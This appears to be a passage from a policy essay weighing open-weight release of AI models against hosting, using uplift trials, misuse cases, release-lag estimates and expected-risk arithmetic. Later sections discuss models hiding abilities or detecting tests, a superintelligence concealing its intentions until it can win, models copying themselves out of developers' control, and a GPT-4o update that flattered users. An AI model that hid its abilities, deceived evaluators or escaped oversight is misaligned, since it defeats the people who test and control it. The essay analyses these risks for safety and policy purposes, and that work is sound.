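An obvious weakness of the test is that OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release. METR (2025), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

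The result is also more than a year old and applies to one model. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then, as GLM-5.3's cybersecurity scores show. A reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

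### How much models help a novice

Tests of a model's answers don't show what a person can do with them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without models. Everyone received safety training and a short course on using models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work.

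Participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the models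 may not have helped at all. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

The trial is especially relevant to open release because the researchers used models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. It therefore roughly compares someone who has an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards with someone a hosted model refuses to help. The worked example assumed that removing the safeguards triples an attacker's chance of success at one of four stages, which is slightly above the top of the range in the trial.

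Small effects could still compound into a large one. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of four stages, the chance of passing all four would rise by a factor of 1.4⁴, or about 3.8. There was no sign of this in the trial, where the estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, but too few people completed them to rule it out.

The trial's main limitation is that few participants completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of those with models to do so. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would.

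The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026 or about attackers with scientific training, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that tests clearly placed Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

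### The chance of a warning

The second assumption was that a developer of a hosted model would learn of the danger in time. The best public evidence on this comes from the same document, in which Anthropic describes five cases of possible biological misuse. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence before. All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant to cause harm.

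The first case began when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system better. A military institute was to carry out the work, though it looked civilian. Anthropic investigated and found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where the company does not offer its models. It banned the accounts in May 2026 and informed other AI companies and government authorities.

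Anthropic got a warning, but banning the accounts did not end the research or the platform's access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partner services that do not store what users write. The operator also used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on bird flu. The filters on Anthropic's better models blocked this work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that they gave mostly clerical help. The safeguards reduced how much the models contributed to the project but did not stop it.

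The filters helped much less in the other three cases. A reseller's customer used Claude to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox. Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the filters let most of this through by design, because the same research can lead to new medicines. Anthropic concluded that it cannot tell good intentions from bad ones here with filters alone, and that it needs to know who its users are and keep records of what they do.

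The five cases can't be used to estimate the chance of a warning, because nobody knows how many similar users Anthropic missed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, but that total covers every kind of violation. A search of 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that Anthropic considers adversarial is more useful. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a company can supervise a hosted model, although it disclosed several failures as well as successes.

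The developer of a hosted model has more chances to notice misuse when an attacker keeps coming back with new problems. Someone who needs only a single document may be finished in an hour. Anthropic found a group in Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong. But by the time Anthropic banned the group, it had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

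Nobody would have seen any of these requests if the users had run an open-weight model on their own machines. In another of Anthropic's cases, a person in China who was building software for suppressing air defences used Claude alongside a model hosted on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the Claude account, but it could not monitor or cut off the other model.

Developers of open-weight models can still get warnings from outsiders. In September 2026, the security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and alerted Moonshot. CBS News reported that Mindgard had received no reply. Whether or not it replied, Moonshot could not correct the copies people already had. OpenAI, by contrast, returned its hosted model GPT-4o to the previous version in 2025 after outside testers found that an update made it flatter users excessively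 and encourage self-harm.

A warning about a user lets the developer close an account, which lowers the event rate, while a warning about the model can lead the developer to withdraw it, which shortens the exposure time. Anthropic's five cases are warnings about users, so they provide little support for the assumption that a developer would withdraw a dangerous model after half a year.

To see the effect of that assumption, let *p* be the chance that the developer gets a warning and withdraws the model after half a year, and suppose it otherwise stays available for five years. The average exposure time is then 0.5*p* + 5(1 − *p*) years. If *p* is 90%, this is 0.95 years, and open release leads to about 16 times as many expected events as hosting. If *p* is 50%, the exposure time is 2.75 years and the factor is about 5.5. If *p* is 0, the factor is 3, which comes entirely from the safeguards.

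Whether anyone gets a warning also depends on what people are looking for. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, considers how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI might happen. It traces the possible attack to specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments. It also sets out two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

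Such predictions are informed guesses and can't be used to estimate *p*, but they can help investigators decide what to check before an attack and what to compare afterwards. The attention to distributors is especially sensible for open-weight models, because a site that offers downloads may notice a dangerous version when the original developer can't.

### How soon an equal open-weight model would appear

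A published model adds risk only until somebody else publishes a model with the same dangerous abilities. The third assumption, that it adds risk for five years, therefore holds only if nobody does so sooner.

Estimates of this lag have been getting shorter. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, based on an index from the research institute Epoch AI that combines 39 benchmarks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives 6 to 12 months, based on work from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimated about four months in May 2026, and UK AISI estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks in July 2026. NIST's finding that GLM-5.2 was comparable to a hosted model about six months older fits these figures.

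Suppose an equivalent open-weight model would appear after half a year. At the worked example's rate of 0.03 events a year, publishing the weights now adds 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 expected events, instead of 0.03 × 5 = 0.15. The hosted model, withdrawn after half a year, still adds 0.005. The tenfold difference in exposure time disappears, leaving only the factor of 3 from the safeguards.

The table gives the result for other lags. It includes the hosted model's risk only until an equally capable open-weight model is available, since attackers then no longer need the hosted one.

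| Time until an equal open-weight model appears | Events added by open release | Events added by hosting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.010 | 0.0033 | 3 |
| 6 months | 0.015 | 0.005 | 3 |
| 7 months | 0.0175 | 0.005 | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 0.03 | 0.005 | 6 |
| 5 years | 0.15 | 0.005 | 30 |

A short lag also leaves less time for a warning to be useful. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months, a warning that leads a developer to withdraw its hosted model after six months comes too late to prevent any attacks, because attackers can switch to the open one.

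The published lags compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. That comparison suits a company considering whether to publish the weights of a leading hosted model, but it may not suit other decisions. Publishing a model that is only about as good as existing open-weight models adds much less to what is already available. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, existing open-weight models had almost no lag behind gpt-oss.

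General benchmarks can also be a poor guide to a specific danger. An open-weight model might match a hosted one at mathematics and programming but know far less about viruses, for instance because its developer filtered the training data. The lag for that danger would then be longer than the index shows. A lag could also be shorter if developers of open-weight models focused on an ability that happened to be dangerous, as seems to be the case with GLM-5.3 and cybersecurity.

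Hosting a model may itself shorten the lag, because rivals can train their own models on its answers. Anthropic says it observed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in one such campaign, which it attributes to Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. It makes similar accusations against Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI, all of which publish model weights. According to Anthropic's own research, a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities even if the copied answers contain little about biology or hacking, and it does not inherit the original's safeguards. These are one company's claims about its competitors, and they don't show how many months the copying saved. If they are right, the hosting of better models has sped up the arrival of some of the open-weight models that would appear "anyway".

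### Small increases that add up

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk add up. Their warning counters a conclusion a developer could draw from the table, that its own release hardly matters.

Suppose the half-year example involved ten developers who could each publish an equally dangerous model, six months apart. The first developer reasons that the second will publish in six months, so its own release adds only 0.015 expected events. If the first holds back, the second can reason the same way about the third, and so on. Each would be right, yet if all ten held back, they would prevent 0.15 expected events over five years, the full amount from the original example.

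The gap can also grow unnoticed when each model is slightly more dangerous than the last. Suppose developers publish ten models over five years, again at half-year intervals, and each raises the event rate by 0.003 a year. Withholding any one of them would delay its increase by only six months, until the next model came out, and so would prevent 0.0015 expected events. The ten separate figures add up to 0.015, but withholding all ten models would prevent 0.0825 expected events over the five years, which is five and a half times as many.

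The smaller figures can still be correct. If a developer has no influence over the others, 0.0015 is the difference its own decision makes. The total could be lower if defences improved between releases. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even a single release's effect on risk is hard to estimate, because it depends on what people would have done without it.

A published model gives rivals something to build on, and it may push them to publish sooner or to release a stronger model in response. If an equal model would appear in half a year anyway, that may be partly because of earlier releases. A developer that holds back could lengthen the lag for everyone, though by how much is unknown.

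The right figure therefore depends on who is deciding. A single company that expects its rivals to publish regardless can use the 0.015 from the half-year example. A government considering a rule for all ten developers should use the 0.15, provided it can enforce the rule. If it can't enforce the rule on two of the ten, and those two would publish in the first year, most of the benefit is lost.

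## Does open release matter if the harm is permanent either way?

A defender of open release can accept that nobody can recall published weights and still ask why this should count against publishing them. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, the victims stay dead whether the model ran on its developer's servers or on the attacker's own machine. The argument has three premises:

1. The harm people fear most is catastrophic and permanent however the developer deploys the model.
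2. The ability to withdraw a model is worth something only if withdrawal can undo that harm.
3. Withdrawal cannot undo it.

If all three are true, being able to withdraw a model has no benefit, so it does not matter that open release makes withdrawal impossible.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related point in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI, meaning how to make it reliably pursue the goals people intend, so hobbyists with open-weight models would not be ruining something the big companies have under control. He doesn't conclude that open release is harmless, and he finds the risk of human misuse more troubling.

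Even if the argument works, it applies only to withdrawal. Whether a developer hosts a model or publishes it could still matter if the two differ in other ways. They do in the worked example, where the assumed event rate triples when attackers remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

### Undoing a harm and preventing one

Withdrawing a model cannot undo a permanent harm, but it can prevent harm that has not yet happened.

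Withdrawing a model after one attack can prevent the next. In the earlier example of yearly attacks, withdrawal saved about 400 people on average. If the harm is terminal, withdrawal helps only if there is a warning beforehand.

A defender could repair the argument by claiming that withdrawal can neither undo the harm nor prevent it. This is true if no warning arrives in time, if the developer ignores the warning, or if the attackers already have everything they need. But these are facts about a particular danger, and they don't follow from the harm being permanent.

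### How bad the harm is and how likely it is

The premise that the harm is catastrophic and permanent under any deployment can mean two things. It can mean that the harm would be equally bad and lasting if it happened, which is often true but doesn't tell us how likely the harm is. Or it can mean that the harm will happen whatever the developer does, which is a prediction that needs its own evidence. The argument seems stronger than it is if a reader accepts the premise in the first sense and then applies it in the second.

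Suppose the harm is terminal and the event rates are those from the worked example, 0.01 a year for the hosted model and 0.03 for the open-weight model. Suppose also that each stays available for five years because nobody gets a warning. By the earlier formula, the chance of disaster is 4.9% with the hosted model and 13.9% with the open-weight model. Open release therefore makes disaster almost three times as likely, even though the ability to withdraw the hosted model makes no difference here, because its developer never learns of a reason to use it.

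This difference matters more, not less, when the harm is worse. If the disaster would kill eight billion people, a difference of nine percentage points in its probability amounts to more than 700 million expected deaths.

Suppose the developer of the hosted model has a 50% chance of getting a warning and withdrawing the model after half a year. The chance of disaster is 0.5% if the warning comes and 4.9% if it doesn't, which averages 2.7%. The table also includes cases in which the rates are equal or extremely high.

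| Events a year (hosted, open) | Chance of a warning after half a year | Disaster with the hosted model | Disaster with the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.03 | None | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.01, 0.03 | 50% | 2.7% | 13.9% |
| 0.03, 0.03 | None | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.03, 0.03 | 50% | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| 1, 3 | None | 99.3% | Over 99.99% |
| 1, 3 | 50% | 69.3% | Over 99.99% |

How the developer deploys the model makes no difference at all only if the rates are equal and there is no warning. It makes almost no difference if the rates are extremely high and the harm comes without warning.

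### When the rates could be equal

The rates would be equal if attackers could get past a hosted model's safeguards as easily as they can remove an open-weight model's. They could also be equal if the danger came from the model's own behaviour, which filters that block users' dangerous requests would not address.

A third possibility is that attackers can soon get an equally capable model elsewhere. Commey treats the time this takes as random, with the same chance of success at every moment. At his illustrative rate for well-resourced attackers, there is a 39% chance that they still have no substitute after one year and a less than 1% chance after five.

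Suppose these attackers cause 0.01 events a year until they find a substitute and 0.03 a year afterwards. With no warning, the chance of disaster over five years is about 12.1% if the developer hosts its model and 13.9% if it publishes the weights, so most of the benefit of hosting is gone. For attackers who never find a substitute, the chance with hosting is only 4.9%, so the argument is more convincing about a foreign intelligence service than about a lone amateur.

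Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights could be the more dangerous choice. In Commey's baseline, defenders who lack access to the model take about 1.43 years on average to find a substitute, while well-resourced attackers take 1.05. Withholding the weights therefore delays the defenders more. If they would have used the model to prevent attacks, harmful events could be more frequent without open release. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish, because open release also helps opportunistic attackers and may cause permanent losses. His figures are assumptions, so they show only that hosting could be more dangerous.

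If a model is equally dangerous whether its developer hosts it or releases its weights, the developer has to decide whether to deploy it at all. In that case, mandatory testing makes sense for both hosted and open-weight models. The tests Anthropic proposed in July 2026 would cover both, and the company said it was not advocating a ban on open-weight models as a category.

### When disaster is almost certain

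If the hosted model causes an average of one disaster a year and the open-weight model causes three, a disaster within five years is almost certain either way, and publishing the weights raises the probability by less than one percentage point. But if a reliable warning always led the developer to withdraw the hosted model after half a year, the five-year chance of disaster would fall from 99.3% to 39%.

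Open release would also make the disaster happen sooner. At these rates, it would take a year on average with the hosted model and four months with the open-weight model. The extra eight months would matter to the people who lived through them, and somebody might find a defence in that time.

The two modes also differ very little when a model is almost harmless, because the chance of disaster is then close to zero either way. The gap is widest between the two extremes. If open release triples the rate of disasters and nobody gets a warning, the gap over five years is largest when the hosted model causes about 0.11 disasters a year. The five-year chance of disaster is then about 42% with the hosted model and 81% with the open-weight model.

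Someone who expects disaster either way should therefore ask how sure they are. Suppose a pessimist gives a 90% chance to the rates of 1 and 3 and a 10% chance to the rates of 0.01 and 0.03. Publishing the weights then adds about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, and 0.9 of those points come from the less likely case. The pessimist should give that case extra attention when choosing between hosting and publishing, because the choice has the most effect there.

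### Harm before any release

A model can also do harm while only its developer is using it. In the Australian Medicare breach of June 2026, which Information Age reported, OpenAI was running the agent internally, so the breach did not depend on whether OpenAI hosted the model for customers or published its weights.

Internal use before release adds to the chance of disaster under both hosting and open release. Suppose the developer uses the model internally for six months without the safeguards it would give a public version, and the event rate during that time is 0.03 a year. The chance of disaster before any release is then 1.5%. With five more years of deployment and no warning, the total is 6.3% for hosting and 15.2% for open release. The gap is still about nine percentage points, so how the developer later deploys the model matters even when internal use is dangerous.

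The choice between hosting a model and publishing it would be irrelevant only if internal use were dangerous enough to make disaster almost certain first. At ten events a year, half a year of internal use would bring a 99.3% chance of disaster, and very few developers would reach that choice. The important decision would then be whether to train the model, or whether to run it once trained.

A smaller internal accident that people survive can serve as a warning while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

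### Alexander on takeover and misuse

Much of the fear of terminal harm is about AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently escape human control and may kill everyone. Alexander thinks the takeover threat from open-weight models is limited. He says the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years, and that this gap will probably persist. If the closed models are aligned and an open one would be dangerous, the closed models would have six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy. Even after that, he expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers.

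He also explains why he has become less worried about openness. When OpenAI planned in 2016 to be open, he and others objected because they expected advanced AI to be an algorithm that could leak, so that anyone who had it could compete with the leading laboratories. Today, he writes, people can use an open-weight model but cannot improve on it, because progress depends on large amounts of computing power.

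If Alexander is right, the warning about a dangerous open-weight model would come before anyone published it, so the developer could withhold the weights and would never need to recall them. But the company that gets the warning may not be the one about to publish, and the two may be in different countries. A warning may also only delay publication, as it did by two weeks with GLM-5.3.

Alexander's reasoning also depends on whether the closed models are aligned. If they aren't, a takeover would probably begin with one of them, because they reach each level of ability first. Open release would then add little to the danger.

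A closed model might be safe only because its developer monitors it closely and limits what it can reach. If someone published an equally capable model, many people would run it without those precautions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than people, raised this possibility when NTIA consulted the public on open weights. It suggested that major developers might eventually learn to stop a model from copying itself out of their control, but that smaller or less careful organisations would be less likely to do so. Tse and colleagues, by contrast, found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse. Nobody has yet seen an AI takeover, so neither view is based on direct experience.

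Alexander is more worried about people using open-weight models for hacking or terrorism, but he doesn't want to campaign for a ban. He thinks the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after one happens, so campaigners should save their influence for dangers where reacting after the first disaster would be too late. He includes AI takeover because he thinks a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He leaves out criminal hacking because he expects governments to act long before it brings down the internet.

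He makes the same argument about biological weapons. Before AI makes attacks 1,000 times as effective, it will make them twice as effective. He notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents killed no one, so an early AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one. He expects even this to lead the government to ban open-weight models.

Alexander recognises that attacks may be so rare, and progress so fast, that no small attack happens in between. Going from twice as effective to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings, or about three years if effectiveness doubles every four months. The chance of at least one AI-assisted attack in that time is about 26% if they happen once every ten years on average, and about 95% if they happen once a year. Alexander expects attacks to become more frequent as AI makes them easier, and he thinks hacking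 alone would alarm governments enough.

Even if the alarm comes early, a ban would not remove the models people had already downloaded. Those copies might matter little while they were only slightly dangerous, but they would matter much more if people later found ways to make them more capable. A new defence may also take longer than six months. Anthropic describes protection against biological agents as a multi-year task even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines, as an example.

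### Mowshowitz on reacting too late

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, agrees that smaller disasters would probably come first if the danger does not arrive too suddenly. But in *AI #179 Part 2* (July 2026), he argues that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that "nothing can fix this", because anyone can easily remove their restrictions. He accepts that some people may think the benefits are worth the danger, and admits that models have had to become more capable than he expected before open release was dangerous.

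Mowshowitz is less confident than Alexander that people would respond in time. He expects no serious response until there is a catastrophe, or at least people get hurt, and he sees the reaction to the attack on Hugging Face as further evidence. By then, he says, it would be too late to keep the weights private.

If people react too late, he expects that either humans will lose control or those who still have control will use it to watch everyone else. The second outcome would mean a good deal of surveillance at best and an authoritarian state at worst. He thinks people would have been much freer if the developer had never published the model.

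Being able to withdraw a model is also valuable when it can't undo the harm, because it can make preventing attacks less intrusive. Suppose a government could prevent every attack, whether the model was hosted or open-weight. With a hosted model, it might need to order one company to switch off its servers. With an open-weight model, it might have to monitor millions of computers. Nobody would die in either case, but the monitoring would take away far more of people's privacy and freedom.

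Governments have less drastic measures available than the ones Mowshowitz predicts. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA, for example, affect very few people. How much freedom people would lose because of an open release depends on whether such narrow measures are enough. They are more likely to be enough for pathogens, which require physical materials, than for hacking, which requires only a computer.

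Hacking may soon test the disagreement. Mowshowitz expects open-weight models to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's hosted model Mythos within about a year. He thinks people will probably patch some of the software in time, put up with some damage, and then face the same problem with the next generation of models. Alexander's view would gain support if early attacks led governments to restrict the next release, and Mowshowitz's would if governments did little until the damage was severe.

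His claim that nothing can fix open-weight models is well supported for the models themselves, since enough further training can undo any safeguard developers now know how to build in. But people can still make a model less dangerous by fixing the things it could attack, as he accepts for software.

### Abilities that tests miss

A small disaster can serve as a warning only if the danger appears gradually. A model might instead hide its abilities during testing and use them only after its developer has published the weights. MIRI warned NTIA in March 2024 that a model that detects a test may behave differently than it would in real use, and cited Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as an early example of a model that detected one. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use.

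Tests can also miss abilities without any deception. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a "capability overhang", in which improvements made after release give a model abilities well beyond those the original tests revealed. Users may find better ways to prompt the model, connect it to new tools or train it further. A developer could therefore test a model honestly, find it safe and publish it, and somebody could still make it dangerous a year later.

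A dangerous model might pass its developer's tests whether it was hosted or open-weight. If somebody discovers the danger after release, the developer can withdraw the model only if it is hosted. But more people can examine an open-weight model, which may make the discovery more likely. MIRI itself considered outside research an important reason to make the models of 2024 more open.

Suppose open release raises the chance of a warning after half a year from 50% to 90%, and people respond with patches and other defences that halve the event rate from then on. The chance of disaster with the open-weight model falls from 13.9% to about 8.5%, compared with 2.7% for the hosted model. Even if a warning were certain, the defences would have to cut the event rate by about 91% to match the hosted model's risk. More warnings are therefore a poor substitute for being able to withdraw the model, unless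 the defences are very effective.

A published model that was secretly hostile would not need to escape, because people would copy it to their own machines and run it there. Few of them would be looking for signs of deception. But most copies would have little computing power, and they would face more capable closed models that might help defenders. A hostile hosted model would start with access to its developer's data centres, so it could be more dangerous than any single copy of an open-weight model, at least until the developer noticed and switched it off. We don't know which differences would matter more, so we can't say whether a takeover would be more likely with open release or with hosting.

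### MIRI and the ability to halt AI

Some people think any sufficiently capable AI would be fatal however its developer deployed it. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task, would lead to human extinction if developers used anything like present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, start from this claim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time.

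If they are right, the case with one and three events a year roughly describes a superintelligent model, and its developer gains almost nothing by hosting it. The developer might get no useful warning, or the model might already be able to stop the developer from withdrawing it.

MIRI's ratings of possible futures fit this view. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a US government project that keeps advanced AI from spreading with a lightly regulated world in which it spreads widely. They rate the risk of misuse as low under the government project and high in the lightly regulated world, but the risk of losing control as high in both. The two futures differ in other ways too, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of open release.

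MIRI still thinks open release matters. In its 2024 response to NTIA, MIRI said that publishing a model's weights is appropriate only if the developer can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm. It believed that the models of the time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, but it wanted to set a precedent for more capable ones, since anyone can use public weights, including malicious or careless actors.

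Barnett and Scher give a further reason. Their main request is that humanity "preserve the option to Halt", meaning to stop dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. A Halt would require an Off Switch, their term for the technology, laws and institutions needed to carry it out. They ask how far AI would have to spread before an Off Switch became infeasible. As one test of whether a model is too dangerous to spread, they suggest asking if the world could still implement an Off Switch were the model open.

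By this test, publishing a model could be disastrous even if the model itself could not kill anyone. It might speed up AI research enough for others to build a fatal system before governments could agree to stop. Suppose the world has a 30% chance of halting in time, publishing the model cuts that chance to 20%, and everyone dies if the world does not halt in time. Publishing then raises the chance of extinction from 70% to 80%, but anyone who tested only the model's ability to help with weapons would miss this added risk.

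Scher and colleagues still think the most important step comes before deployment. They write that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained", because governments would otherwise have to control who runs such systems as well as who trains new ones. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise proposes limits on open release, but notes that authorities could keep a model from spreading by preventing its training.

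Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. OpenAI used about five times that many to train gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are already public. The agreement would let people keep using existing models, so Scher and colleagues evidently don't think the open-weight models of 2025 had made a halt impossible.

A more dangerous open-weight model would be harder to accommodate. The agreement would ban clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. This would make it difficult to train a frontier model in secret, but running a model takes far less hardware than training it. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB, so three of these chips could hold it. If somebody published a dangerous model of that size, governments would have to find every small group of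 chips that could run it, even if they had halted all large training runs.

Many experts put the chance of extinction much lower than MIRI does. Scher and colleagues note that many put it at around 10%, which they argue is still unacceptable. For someone who accepts the lower figure, disaster is not inevitable, and a threefold difference in the event rate could decide whether it happens.

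## Permanent losses from not releasing a model openly

In the two-period example, a developer that published its weights a year late lost only a year of benefits. Defenders of open release think a delay can cause much larger losses, some of them permanent.

A developer that withholds a model's weights can publish them at any later time, but it may not be able to undo the effects of the delay. While the weights stay private, outsiders may fail to finish research or build defences by the time they are needed. A few companies or governments may also gain power that nobody can later take back.

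Getting a model late causes permanent harm if someone dies whom earlier work would have saved, or if the delay makes the work miss a deadline. Otherwise, people can usually make up for the lost time, even though the time itself is gone, as in Sunstein's example of an afternoon spent playing tennis. A start-up that gets a model a year late, for example, can have a bad year and then catch up.

Safety research may have a deadline after which a delay becomes a permanent loss. Suppose researchers need five years to learn how to control a very capable AI if they can study open-weight models, and six years if they can't. If developers build that AI after seven years, the extra year matters little. But if they build it after five and a half, researchers without open weights won't yet know how to control it, which could be catastrophic. Nobody knows when such an AI will be built, so the loss from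 withholding a model is a matter of probability, just like the harm from publishing it.

### Research that needs the weights

CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025) gives some evidence of what researchers do with weights. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require the weights, and more than 130 that used closed models. It found that researchers with closed models did almost nothing with them except send inputs and study the outputs. Researchers with weights could also retrain a model on new data or examine its internal parameters.

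Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of hosted models regularly retire old versions, which stops other scientists from repeating earlier experiments. Developers can restore access to a retired model as long as they keep its weights. Kapoor and colleagues also caution that weights are not enough for some research. To trace where a model's biases come from, for example, researchers need the training data, which most developers of open models don't prioritize sharing.

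This evidence shows that access to model weights makes more kinds of research possible. It doesn't show how much that research improves safety, or that researchers need the weights to be public. A developer can share the weights with vetted researchers instead, though someone could leak a copy.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated both the harms and the benefits of open release. He considered models that could significantly help amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, make biological weapons. He guessed that publishing the weights of such models would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than offering the models only in hosted form with good safeguards.

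Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks the open-weight models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". At exactly 0.1%, or one in a thousand, the expected number of deaths is

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 a year,

which is less than a third of his total. To reach 100,000 with pandemics of that size alone, the increase would have to be about 0.33% a year, and that is a lot more than 0.1%.

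The remainder has to come partly from pandemics worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt says that deaths from pandemics have a heavy-tailed distribution, so a few extreme events account for much of the average. In an invented example, if the models raise the yearly chance of a COVID-sized pandemic by 0.2 percentage points, they cause 60,000 expected deaths. An extra chance of one in 10,000 of a pandemic that kills 400 million people would add the other 40,000. Much of the total can therefore depend on an event so rare that nobody can measure its probability. Greenblatt also thinks one attack might inspire others, as happens with mass shootings, and he calls the estimate quite uncertain.

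In a comment on Greenblatt's post, Vasco Grilo compared the figure with past deaths from epidemics and pandemics. He calculated that these killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, or about 2.36 million people a year at the 2025 population. An extra 100,000 deaths would be an increase of about 4%. Grilo said he had little idea whether that was too high or too low.

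Expert forecasts don't settle the question either. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked experts in biosecurity and biology to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median answer as 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The median fell back to 0.4% if governments also required closed weights, protection against jailbreaks, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

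The difference between 1.25% and 0.4% is 0.85 percentage points, which would mean 850 expected deaths a year if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, and 255,000 if each killed 30 million. Greenblatt's figure lies within this range, but so do figures a hundred times smaller. The forecasts also combine closed weights with the other measures, so they don't show how many of these deaths open release would cause.

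Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

### Why he thinks the benefits are probably larger

Greenblatt does not think the everyday benefits of open models justify 100,000 deaths a year. He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Open release would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1% to make up for that, and he doubts it would.

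Greenblatt's case for the benefits of open weights rests on the risk of AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30%. He expects takeover and other dangers from AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights let people outside the AI companies retrain models freely, study them without their safeguards and examine their internal workings. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks this research access and public awareness both lower the chance of a takeover, and that awareness also makes it harder for a group to seize power with AI.

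By a rough calculation, a small effect would be enough. If the open-weight models were dangerous for five years, they would kill 500,000 people in expectation. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion. Open release would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the 1.6 billion figure by more than one part in 3,200.

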